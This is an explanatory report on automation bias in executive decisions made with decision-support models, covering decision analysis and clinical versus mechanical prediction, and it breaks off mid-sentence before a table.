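# Automation bias in executive decisions made with decision-support models

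## What is automation bias, and why is it hard to see in leaders' decisions?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated aid more weight than its reliability justifies, either over other evidence or in place of it. A simple example is a driver who follows a navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Psychologists named the bias in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and most research since then has dealt with pilots, clinicians and laboratory volunteers.

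Chief executives, boards, ministers and military commanders also use automated aids. Before a company buys a rival, its finance team builds a valuation model. A planning unit may draw a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events used to calculate which option has the best expected result. A staff member may ask a chatbot to lay out courses of action. These are all decision-support models, meaning formal or AI systems that inform a choice a person still makes. It is harder to tell whether leaders rely on them too much or too little than it is with pilots, more because of the kind of decisions leaders make than because of their psychology.

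### The term and its two errors

The term "automation bias" comes from work in the 1990s by two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Flight computers by then calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and Mosier and Skitka studied how this changed the crew's own judgement. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The worry was that crews would rely on the aid and stop checking the instruments themselves. The aviation industry had brought in automation to reduce human error, but Skitka warned in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project, that it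 might instead create new kinds of error.

She and Mosier distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error happens when a person follows an aid's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose a chief executive is considering buying a competitor, and the valuation model puts the competitor's worth well above the asking price. The model's figures depend on orders from the competitor's largest customer, but the sales director has reported that this customer is about to leave. A chief executive who reads both the valuation and the report, and still buys the competitor on the model's advice, makes a commission error.

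An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a board might track its suppliers on a dashboard that rates each one green, amber or red. One supplier stays green because the dashboard uses last year's accounts, even though the trade press has reported for weeks that the firm cannot pay its staff. No director raises the problem because nothing on the dashboard is red. An omission error may leave no record for anyone to find later, unlike a commission error, which leaves the bad advice on file.

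Neither error requires artificial intelligence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) count the British Post Office affair as an instance of automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for embezzlement. Those who relied on the system had substantial evidence that it was wrong, but still preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

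Mosier and Skitka's early definition identifies automation bias by the errors it causes, whereas Kahn and colleagues define it as a tendency to rely too much on automation. Only the second definition covers someone who relies too much on an aid that happens to be right. It suits leaders better, because a board may make only one decision of a given kind, and a good result can hide the bias.

### Trust, reliance and aversion

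Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though people often discuss automation bias as if it were simply too much trust in machines. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies this distinction from automation research to executives. A minister may have a low opinion of an official forecast and still build a budget on it because there is no time to commission another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. An executive may also praise the company's forecasting model but overrule it every quarter. A survey in which executives rate their trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of whether they have an automation bias.

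Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and the difficulty is deciding which advice that is. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as being able to tell the two apart and act on the difference. These definitions work well as long as someone knows which advice is correct.

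Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance can be unfair to the person who decides. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten, and a manager working alone would be right seven times in ten. If she cannot tell the good advice from the bad, her best option is to follow the aid every time, and one decision in ten will then count as overreliance. Few people would call that a bias. A definition that works outside the laboratory has to consider what the person could have known. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, as far as the available evidence allows. A leader who follows a forecast that later fails has still relied on it justifiably if there was no good reason to doubt it at the time. Applying this definition requires someone to judge what the evidence allowed, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

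Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues contrast this "disuse" with overreliance, or "misuse", terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out in 1997. An executive who rejects a model that is worse than the alternative is being sensible, not showing aversion. But even a mediocre forecast can be worth considering, because it may still be more accurate than the management team's guess.

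### Four things an aid can supply

Overreliance takes different forms depending on what the aid provides. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions a system can automate into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This report doesn't cover the last, because a person using a decision-support model still makes the choice. In practice, the other three give a leader four different products.

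The simplest output of a decision-support model is an alert, a signal that one thing needs attention, such as a loan covenant close to breach or an unusual movement of troops. Once leaders are used to being alerted to problems, they take a week without alerts to be safe. This leads to omission errors, in which they fail to act on a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Models also make predictions, such as next year's demand or the probability that a drug will pass its trial. A prediction leaves most of the decision open, because the leader must still supply the options and decide how much to value each outcome. Leaders who rely too heavily on a prediction usually forget the conditions it depends on. Hill gives the example of a company that enters an unfamiliar market on the basis of a historical forecast, without asking whether the history applies.

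A recommendation goes further and names an option, such as buying, closing the plant or not launching. Researchers can study commission errors most easily with recommendations, because the person either takes the advice or does not.

The fourth product is a set of drafted options, which an AI model writes for a person to choose among, often with arguments for and against each. On an older scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, as reproduced by the engineering reference site PetroWiki, suggesting options is one level below suggesting options and proposing one of them. That ordering may mislead executives, because someone who rejects three of four options will feel firmly in charge even though the best course may never have been among them. The terms "commission" and "omission" don't fit this case well. The closest description is an omission error in which the person misses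 an alternative instead of a hazard.

A single board paper can contain all four, and a director may be properly sceptical of its forecast but never wonder who drew up the list of options.

### What sets executive decisions apart

Skitka's laboratory task differed from executive decisions because the right answer was always visible to the participants and recorded by the experimenter. Students monitored a simulated flight display with gauges, a map and an automated aid. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of these and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Radiology is less clear-cut, but radiologists read scans every working day, and a biopsy or later scan often settles whether a reading was correct.

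Little of this holds for an executive, partly because the decisions are rare. A pilot can learn over hundreds of flights how often a warning system gives false alarms, but a chief executive who makes two or three large acquisitions in a career cannot learn in the same way how much to trust an acquisition model. The model's builders may not know either, if nobody has compared its past output with what happened.

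Results also come late and depend partly on luck. It takes years to learn whether a new factory was a good investment, and meanwhile interest rates can move, a competitor can fail, or the sponsoring executive can leave. Hill therefore argues that nobody should reduce the quality of a judgement to its eventual success, and suggests that leaders check assumptions and the quality of evidence early, before the outcome is known.

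Often nobody can say, even afterwards, what the right decision was. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a paper on whether AI can forecast the fortunes of new ventures, lists the absence of an objectively correct solution at the time of choice among the defining features of strategic judgement, along with uncertainty about the future and delayed feedback. Hindsight helps only partly. If a company declines a merger, nobody can observe how the merged company would have performed. People also disagree about objectives. For example, a plant closure that was right for shareholders may have been wrong for the minister who subsidised the plant. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about personal and ethical choices, which have no benchmark for a correct answer. Overreliance is harder to detect in such choices and may do more harm.

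The last difference is that the advice comes through other people. A pilot reads the warning directly, whereas a chief executive reads a strategy team's paper, which drew on an analyst's summary of a model's output. Hill calls the loss of caveats that can happen along the way "qualification attrition". An analyst finds that option A does best if demand holds and one particular supplier stays in business, and adds that confidence is moderate. By the time the finding reaches the board, it has become "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". This can happen without anyone being careless, because each shortening is reasonable on its own. Hill offers this as a theory, does not measure how often it happens, and notes that organisations lost caveats in this way long before AI. Generative AI may make it worse by producing more intermediate documents, faster, and making them look finished.

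Leaders may not even know that a model was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that US forces came close to intercepting a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. A commander in that position may not be showing automation bias at all, since the commander relied on a colleague's report and it was the analyst who relied on the machine. The organisation as a whole still gave a model's output too much weight, but the place to catch the mistake was several levels below the person with the authority to act. Staff can also protect a leader, since a good analyst will throw out a bad forecast before anyone senior sees it. The effect of having more people between the model and the decision depends on whether their doubts about the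 output are passed on.

### What can be observed, and what must be inferred

Researchers have several ways to count overreliance directly in experiments where they know the right answer. In a boardroom, someone has to infer it, usually from documents and recollections. They have to ask whether anyone tested the assumption behind the recommendation, whether the board saw contrary evidence and how it responded, and whether it would have chosen differently if the model had favoured another option.

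The outcome of a decision is a poor guide to whether automation bias affected it. Two companies might build similar plants on similar forecasts, with the same unexamined assumption about energy prices. If prices stay low in one country and double in the other, only one board will face an inquiry, though both made the same mistake. Published cases of leaders misled by models are therefore mostly ones that ended badly, and the investigators knew the outcome when they looked for warnings. A failed project that had a model is weak evidence of automation bias, because the model may have been the best guide available, or the executives may have chosen the project first and commissioned the model to support it.

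Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. About half of the 22 listed as a limitation that their participants had no expertise or stake in the task. So the clearest evidence, which comes from the laboratory, is about people unlike executives answering different kinds of questions. Evidence about executives tends to come from single decisions whose right answer is still debatable.

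### Trusting one's own judgement too much

A leader who sets a model aside still relies on something, usually a private forecast whose inputs nobody else has seen. The leader can give that forecast too much weight, just as with a model's, and this error is as much a part of the subject as automation bias. Experienced people know things that a model doesn't, such as that a key engineer is about to resign. But, as Hill puts it, an executive's confidence or intuition does not by itself justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. In one of Kahn and colleagues' cases, about a US Navy weapons system, the harm came from a bias against the automation.

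Rejecting sound advice from a model is as hard to see as relying on models too much, and for the same reasons. An executive who overrules a sound forecast and is lucky will be remembered as bold, and one who declines a good investment against the model's advice may never learn what the company missed. Warnings about automation bias can make this error more common if they teach leaders that accepting a recommendation looks passive and rejecting one looks like judgement. The only fair test is to compare the model with whatever the leader would have used instead. A sales forecast that misses by a fifth is still worth following if management's own estimates miss by a third, but the company can find that out only if someone recorded those estimates.

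## How does decision analysis turn a hard choice into a model?

Decision analysis structures a choice by its options, uncertainties, probabilities and values. Many of the models that reach a board or a minister come from it, directly or indirectly. Somebody chose every number in such a model, so a leader who knows the steps can ask where a number came from and how much the answer depends on it. Few leaders do the calculations themselves, and they don't need to, but someone who has never worked through a small example has little basis for judging how far to trust a large model.

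### Origins

The decision tree reached a wide audience of managers in July 1964, when the *Harvard Business Review* published *Decision Trees for Decision-Making* (Magee, 1964). Magee described a company he called Stygian Chemical Industries, which had to choose between a small plant and a large one for a new product. The company could build a small plant and enlarge it later if the product sold well, so the managers could not put a value on the small plant until they had worked out whether they would enlarge it. Magee's tree let them work out that later choice first.

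Decision analysis builds on older mathematics. Between the wars, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out how to treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to put a number on someone's attitude to risk. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, combined these ideas with the engineering practice of modelling whole systems. INFORMS (2026) credits him with coining "decision analysis" as a term for methods of "engineering good decisions". In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Howard Raiffa of Harvard, the field's other founder, lists Ronald Howard's 1966 conference paper as the first published paper to use the term.

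Raiffa came to the field from statistics. He recalls that supervising a dissertation on how oil and gas operators decide where to drill convinced him that statistical decision theory was too confining for such problems. His 1968 textbook, also called *Decision Analysis*, introduced the method to business schools.

### Options, uncertainties and values

Suppose a firm has to decide whether to launch a new product. An analyst first lists the options, which here are to launch or not to launch. Next come the uncertainties, the things that affect the result but that the firm does not control. The only one in this example is whether demand will be high or low. Real demand could fall anywhere in between, but two cases keep the decision tree small enough to read, and the analyst can add more if the answer turns out to depend on them.

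"High demand" is too vague to attach a probability to, since the sales director and the finance director may mean different things by it. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a practitioners' textbook, describes a check for this, the clairvoyance test. The analyst imagines a person who can see the future perfectly but cannot guess what anybody means. This person could not answer "Will demand be high?" but could answer "Will the firm sell more than 200,000 units in the first two years?" If the two directors still disagree about the probability after the question is reworded this way, their disagreement is about the market and not the wording.

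Each path through the tree then needs a value. Launching earns the firm 100 million if demand is high and loses 50 million if demand is low, and not launching brings in nothing. This step is often harder when the outcomes are not all measured in money. A minister deciding whether to close a small hospital has to compare savings, travelling times and deaths, and somebody has to say how much of one is worth how much of another. Analysts can help the minister state those weights consistently, but they have no special authority over what the weights should be.

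### Getting probabilities from experts

The firm has never launched this product before, so it has no record of how often demand turns out high. Instead, it asks the people who know the market best to estimate the probability, a process analysts call elicitation. A careful analyst asks what would have to happen for the expert to be badly wrong, and asks for the extreme cases before the likely one, because people tend to stay close to the first figure they mention. In this example, the sales director answers these questions and then puts the probability of high demand at 0.3.

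The firm's number may be unreliable, because people asked for probabilities are usually too sure of themselves. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) collected evidence on calibration, the agreement between people's stated confidence and how often they are right. In experiments where people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value, the true value fell outside it 20 to 50% of the time, rather than 2%. In another experiment, people first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They then gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, which imply at least 98% confidence, on about a third of their answers, but only 83% of those answers were right.

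Experts can be overconfident too. Slovic and colleagues report a study by Hynes and Vanmarcke in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Engineers and mechanics may well be better calibrated on tasks they repeat every week, but a chief executive's biggest decisions are more like the one-off embankment prediction.

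### Calculating from the end backwards

The analyst can now compute the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. For the launch this is 0.3 × 100 million minus 0.7 × 50 million, or minus 5 million. Not launching is worth zero, so the firm should not launch.

The 5 million loss is the average over many launches like this one. Any single launch either earns 100 million or loses 50 million. A firm that makes dozens of medium-sized bets a year can sensibly go by the average, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Going by the average is harder to defend for a single bet large enough to bankrupt the firm.

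An analyst works backwards through a decision tree that has more than a single choice and a single uncertainty. The analyst starts with the results at the far right and moves left one step at a time, replacing each chance event with its expected value. At each choice, the analyst keeps the option with the highest value and crosses out the rest. For Stygian Chemical, this means settling whether the company would enlarge a small plant after good early sales before comparing the small plant with the large one. The method assumes that the managers will make the best choice when they get there. A company that in practice never admits a plant was too small should not count the option to enlarge it at full value.

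### How much each number matters

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. If p is the probability of high demand, the launch is worth (150p − 50) million, which is zero when p is one third. The sales director's estimate of 0.3 is just below that, so the recommendation is not to launch. At 0.35, the launch would be worth 2.5 million and the firm should go ahead. No sales director can tell 0.30 from 0.35, and the evidence on calibration suggests that most could not tell 0.2 from 0.5.

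The advice also depends on the other inputs. At a probability of 0.3, the firm should launch if the gain from high demand is above about 117 million or the loss from low demand is below about 43 million. A finance director who cut the possible loss by 8 million, perhaps by renting a production line instead of buying one, would reverse the advice without any new information about customers.

A board that reads only "do not launch" cannot tell how close the call was. The break-even figure is usually the caveat most worth keeping when a finding is summarized for the board. A director who hears "do not launch unless you think the chance of high demand is better than one in three" can use private knowledge to judge whether the chance is that high.

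Howard (1971), in *Proximal Decision Analysis*, ran these checks in two ways, first with the decision held fixed and then with the decision-maker free to change it in response. In the launch example, if the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the value of launching rises by 30 million, from minus 5 to plus 25. A firm that is free to choose gains only 25 million, because at 0.3 it would have stayed out and lost nothing.

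### What it is worth to find out

When the choice is this close, the firm might do better to learn more before deciding. The value of information is how much a forecast, test or adviser improves the expected result of a decision. The firm can find the upper limit of this value by imagining a perfect forecast. The forecast would predict high demand three times in ten, and the firm would then launch and earn 100 million. Otherwise it would stay out and earn nothing. That averages 30 million, against zero without the forecast, so perfect information is worth 30 million and no market research on demand can be worth more.

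Howard called this the value of clairvoyance and compared it with the value of "wizardry", the ability to control an uncertain quantity rather than only foresee it. A firm that could guarantee high demand would earn 100 million for certain, so controlling demand is worth up to 100 million, more than three times as much as foreseeing it. A firm that spends its whole budget on forecasting might ask whether a large customer would sign a contract in advance.

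Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the firm can run a trial in a few shops that gives a yes or a no. The trial has a hit rate of 80%, meaning it gives a yes for 80% of products that will have high demand, and a false-alarm rate of 20%, meaning it also gives a yes for 20% of products that will have low demand. It's easiest to see what this does by imagining 100 such products:

| Demand | Products | Yes from the trial | No from the trial |
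|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Low | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| All | 100 | 38 | 62 |

Of the 38 products that get a yes, 24 have high demand, so a yes raises the probability of high demand from 0.3 to 0.63. This is well above one third, so the firm should launch. After a no, the probability falls to about 0.1 (6 out of 62), and the firm should stay out. Over the 100 products, the firm launches 38, earns 24 × 100 million and loses 14 × 50 million, for a net gain of 1,700 million, or 17 million per product. Without the trial the firm would have made nothing, so the trial is worth 17 million.

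People who see the 80% often expect a yes from the trial to mean an 80% chance of success. The probability is lower because products with low demand are more than twice as common to begin with, and even a fairly good trial gives some of them a yes.

The sales director's guess affects the value of the trial much less than it affects the launch decision. If the true starting probability is between 0.2 and 0.4, the trial is worth between 8 million and 20 million. So if the trial costs 5 million, two directors who put the chance at 0.25 and 0.35 should both vote for it, even though they would disagree about launching. The calculation assumes that the firm knows the trial's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it rarely knows these rates for a human adviser or a new AI model.

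### Attitude to risk

A loss of 50 million is minor for some firms and ruins others, but an expected value calculation counts it the same in both cases. Decision analysts account for this with a utility function, which measures how much each outcome matters to the person who bears it.

The analyst can build the utility scale for the launch by asking the board how high the probability of high demand would have to be before it was just willing to launch. A board that cares only about averages would answer one third, while a more cautious board might say one half. The analyst assigns a utility of 0 to the worst result, losing 50 million, and 1 to the best, earning 100 million. For the cautious board, staying out then has a utility of 0.5, because the board considers it exactly as good as an even chance of the best and worst results. After a yes from the trial, the expected utility of launching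 is 0.63, which is higher than 0.5, so this board still launches.

A board that requires at least a two-thirds probability of success would not launch even after a positive trial result. The trial is worth nothing to this board because no result could change its decision, so it should not pay for one at any price. Boards sometimes commission such studies anyway, to have something on file.

Asking about every pair of results would be tedious in a large tree, so analysts often assume a formula, commonly u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R). Here x is the result in money and R is the firm's risk tolerance, which is larger for firms that can bear larger losses. The break-even probability for the launch is 0.51 with an R of 100 million and 0.67 with an R of 50 million, so the two cautious boards above behave much like firms with those tolerances. As R grows, the break-even probability falls back toward one third.

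The choice of R can hide a conflict of interest. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies may want this one to take the gamble, while the executive whose career depends on the launch may not. The formula doesn't determine whose attitude toward risk should count, but writing R down gives the two sides a specific number to debate.

### Whether to seed a hurricane

In 1972 Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North published an analysis in the journal *Science* of a much bigger decision. The US government had been running Project Stormfury, in which aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to try to weaken their winds. According to Wikipedia's *Project Stormfury*, scientists could seed a storm only if it had less than a 10% chance of approaching inhabited land within a day. After they seeded Hurricane Debbie in 1969, its winds dropped sharply, and officials had to consider whether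 to seed a storm that was heading for a city.

The decision tree in the 1972 hurricane study had two options, to seed the storm or not. The main uncertainty under both was how the storm's peak winds would change before it reached land, since hurricanes strengthen and weaken by themselves. The branches included the possibility that seeding did nothing. The analysts estimated property damage from wind speed. Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011), in *Does It Make Sense to Modify Tropical Cyclones?*, report that the study considered a range of average damage with a 5% upper bound of about $250 million in 1969 prices.

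The analysis favoured seeding because expected damage was lower with it. Howard, Matheson and North recommended that the government allow seeding of threatening hurricanes in an emergency and continue to experiment. The government does not cause natural hurricanes, but if officials seed one and it then strengthens, as it might have done anyway, people will blame them and perhaps sue. The study put a cost on that responsibility and counted it against seeding. Klima and colleagues summarise the study as concluding that seeding would impose a "great responsibility" on policy makers. An article on hurricane modification in *Resources*, a magazine of the period, raised worries about rainfall and ecology that are even harder to put a cost on.

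The government never seeded a hurricane that threatened the US coast, and it closed Stormfury in 1983. Klima and colleagues say the reasons were a lack of statistically significant results and a technique that wasn't viable. Scientists had learned that hurricanes contain too little of the supercooled water that silver iodide is supposed to freeze. They had also learned that unseeded hurricanes often go through the same changes as seeded ones, so Debbie may well have weakened without seeding.

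The 1972 recommendation was defensible on the evidence then available, and its call for more experiments was sound, since experiments are how people found out that seeding didn't work. But the decision tree could not make up for how little anybody knew about the natural behaviour of hurricanes. The probability that seeding worked came from expert judgement about a handful of storms, and the rest of the calculation depended on it.

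Klima and colleagues returned to the question with a different technique, pumps that bring cold water to the sea surface in front of a storm. They took a storm like Hurricane Andrew of 1992 and gave its direction, forward speed and wind speed three possible changes each, producing 27 possible storms. They then compared the damage with pumps to the damage with storm shutters and stronger roofs. Pumps could reduce net losses more in a very intense storm, but shutters and stronger roofs did better in average storms, and their protection did not depend on a successful deployment. Natural variation between storms mattered more than either measure. The researchers explicitly assumed throughout that the pumps would work as advertised, and a minister's summary would have to include that assumption.

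### Does the method improve results?

Many organisations have used decision analysis and liked it, but their satisfaction is limited evidence that it improves decisions. *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, a review of the field, distinguishes between whether decision-makers find a model helpful and whether it helps them make better decisions, and says the second is harder to establish.

The best-known attempt to put a figure on the benefit of decision analysis is Clemen and Kwit's (2001) *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*. Working from Kodak's records, they estimated that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. They also credit it with more careful thinking about alternatives and a better understanding of risk. The value was hard to estimate because most such projects are one-offs, with no similar cases to compare.

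The estimate is still weak evidence. Nobody can observe how Kodak would have done without analysts, and nobody randomly assigned projects to be analysed or not. Estimates of this kind also tend to measure the gain as the expected value of the option rated best in the analysis minus that of the option managers would otherwise have chosen. Both figures come from the model whose usefulness is in question, so an over-optimistic model would show a larger benefit than an accurate one. Kodak did badly in the following decade as photography went digital, but that is little evidence for or against the method.

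In 2008, Robert Clemen, who worked on the Kodak estimate, called on decision analysts to measure whether their methods work, according to the article *Analysis Placebo*. He would call a method "strongly effective" if it measurably improved outcomes, such as investment returns or the number of industrial accidents, and "weakly effective" if its users only preferred its results or felt satisfied with the process. The Kodak estimate falls between the two because it counts money but relies partly on the model's own figures.

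Decision analysis assumes that a person who estimates the parts of a judgement and combines them arithmetically will do better than one who guesses the answer directly. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, a research report for the US military, set out to test this assumption by comparing both kinds of judgement with what had happened. It warns that "dogmatic" decomposition, done at the cost of conceptual simplicity, can produce worse conclusions than unaided judgement. This fits ordinary experience, since a sales director may have a good feel for whether a product will sell but none for each of the separate probabilities an analyst wants from her.

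In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980), Howard called decision analysis the most effective decision methodology yet advanced. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), he admitted that it had "not become commonplace even in very important decisions". Both can be true, but if leaders seldom used the method, its successes came from the organisations most inclined to use it well.

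Even without such evidence, the method gives the firm a written record. After the launch, the firm can look up the 0.3, compare it with what happened to this product and others, and learn over the years whether its sales directors are too pessimistic.

### What a tree hides

The calculation covers only the branches the analyst drew. If the analyst leaves out an important possibility, the arithmetic will still be correct and the page will look just as complete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such omissions. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, that showed why a car might fail to start.

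The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh category covered all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures each category caused. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six branches removed. All the students were told that the main branches probably did not cover every possibility, which was why the tree included "all other problems".

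Students who saw a shortened tree should have moved the share of the missing branches into "other". They moved only a little of it. The researchers then repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gaps | "Other" in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
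| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People shifted the missing share of the blame to the categories still listed. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%. One likely explanation is that people begin by spreading the blame roughly evenly over the listed categories and then adjust too little for what they know.

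Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They moved about two fifths of the missing share into "other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about a sixth. Knowledge seems to have helped, though the comparison involves only 13 mechanics who saw the full tree and 16 who did not. It's still a poor result for people who repair cars for a living, since the missing causes included the starter motor.

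In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start. A project team's risk register gives a board a similar list. If directors respond the same way, leaving out half the risks will make the project look safer and make them worry more about the risks that remain, which may be the wrong ones.

Howard's 1980 assessment lists early critics' other objections, including that breaking a problem into parts can misshape it, that "soft" or "fragile" considerations can drop out, and that the process may make a questionable decision look legitimate. In the hospital closure, for example, an analyst in a hurry models the savings and leaves out a soft consideration, the town's attachment to its hospital, because only the savings come with a figure.

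The launch tree has no branch for a product recall or for a smaller launch. After a yes from the trial, launching is worth about 45 million, but a one in ten chance of a recall, at a total loss of 400 million, would reduce that to almost nothing. Selling in one region might earn 20 million if demand is high and lose 5 million if it is low. With the sales director's original 0.3 chance of high demand and no trial, a regional launch would be worth 2.5 million, more than either option on the page. Whether an analyst or an AI model drew the tree, a board that checked every figure in it would find them all correct and still miss the regional launch.

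## Do models decide better than experienced leaders?

An executive and a formula can combine the same facts differently. Psychologists call the executive's way clinical prediction, because the first comparisons involved clinicians, and the formula's way statistical or mechanical prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation. A board uses the clinical method when it discusses the candidates for a post and then votes, and the mechanical method when it scores each candidate on five measures and appoints the one with the highest total. The mechanical method outperforms the clinical one more often than most executives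 would guess, but most of the evidence comes from decisions unlike theirs.

### Seventy years of comparisons

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the best-known early comparison in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' academic success or patients' propensity for violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein (2009) recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas were still more accurate in almost every case.

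*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with predictions made by formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, the formulas were better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The clinicians' experience did not change the pattern. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included interviews, which is relevant to boards because few would appoint a chief executive without one.

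In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) count a tie between an algorithm and human judgment as a win for the algorithm, because algorithms cost less. That makes sense for a bank with thousands of loan applications a year, but less for a company weighing one acquisition, where building a good model may cost more than asking people already on the payroll.

The comparisons are also fairest to the formula when both sides use the same recorded facts, but executives often know things that nobody has recorded. The 136 studies dealt with health and behaviour, so they provide no direct evidence about mergers or wars.

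### Very crude formulas also do well

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas mostly don't need careful statistical tuning to beat human judges. He put graduate students' admission-test scores, their earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college on a common scale and averaged the three. The average had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though this figure is rough because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. Equal weights beat the average human judge in all five of the datasets he compared.

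One of Dawes's other examples is closer to business. Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities on its own classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes pointed to this ratio after the outcomes were known, so some of its lead may be luck.

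The weights matter little because different weightings of the same facts tend to give similar rankings. Suppose one director thinks cash flow matters twice as much as market growth, and another thinks the reverse. If the two measures vary equally across projects and are uncorrelated, the directors' scores will still have a correlation of 0.8. If cash flow and growth tend to rise together, the correlation will be higher. The directors could therefore disagree about the weights and still fund nearly the same projects.

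People still have to choose the facts a model uses. In a study that Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The doctors knew what to look for and combined their observations poorly, so their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using their coded observations did.

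Dawes also reports a city's leaders using this division of labour. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those measures. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh the measures, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that the experts had rated as better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. This case is much closer to an executive's situation than predicting grades is, because there was no record of past outcomes from which to estimate weights. Dawes gives no figures for what happened on the street, so the case shows only that the method settled the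 dispute and chose a bullet the experts rated well.

### People weigh the same facts differently each time

Formulas do better mainly because they are consistent. People's judgements vary by chance, which Kahneman and colleagues call noise. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their two figures differed by 71% on average.

Researchers have also measured the variation between people, using a method called a noise audit. About 70 professionals at one financial firm and 50 at another each put a dollar amount on the same few realistic cases. The researchers calculated the average difference between two randomly chosen colleagues as a percentage of the pair's average, so estimates of $600 and $1,000 are 50% apart. Executives at the two firms expected differences of 5 to 10%, but the actual averages were 48% and 60%. Professionals with five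 or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. A noise audit doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a company could use one for judgements whose results take a decade to arrive.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much inconsistency costs in choosing managers. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each on seven dimensions, such as leadership and judgement, and then giving an overall rating. The researchers replaced the overall rating with formulas. One formula added up the seven scores. Another drew seven positive weights at random and applied the same weights to every candidate, and a third drew new random weights for each candidate. They repeated the random draws 10,000 times. The table gives the correlation of each method with the supervisors'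 ratings of job performance:

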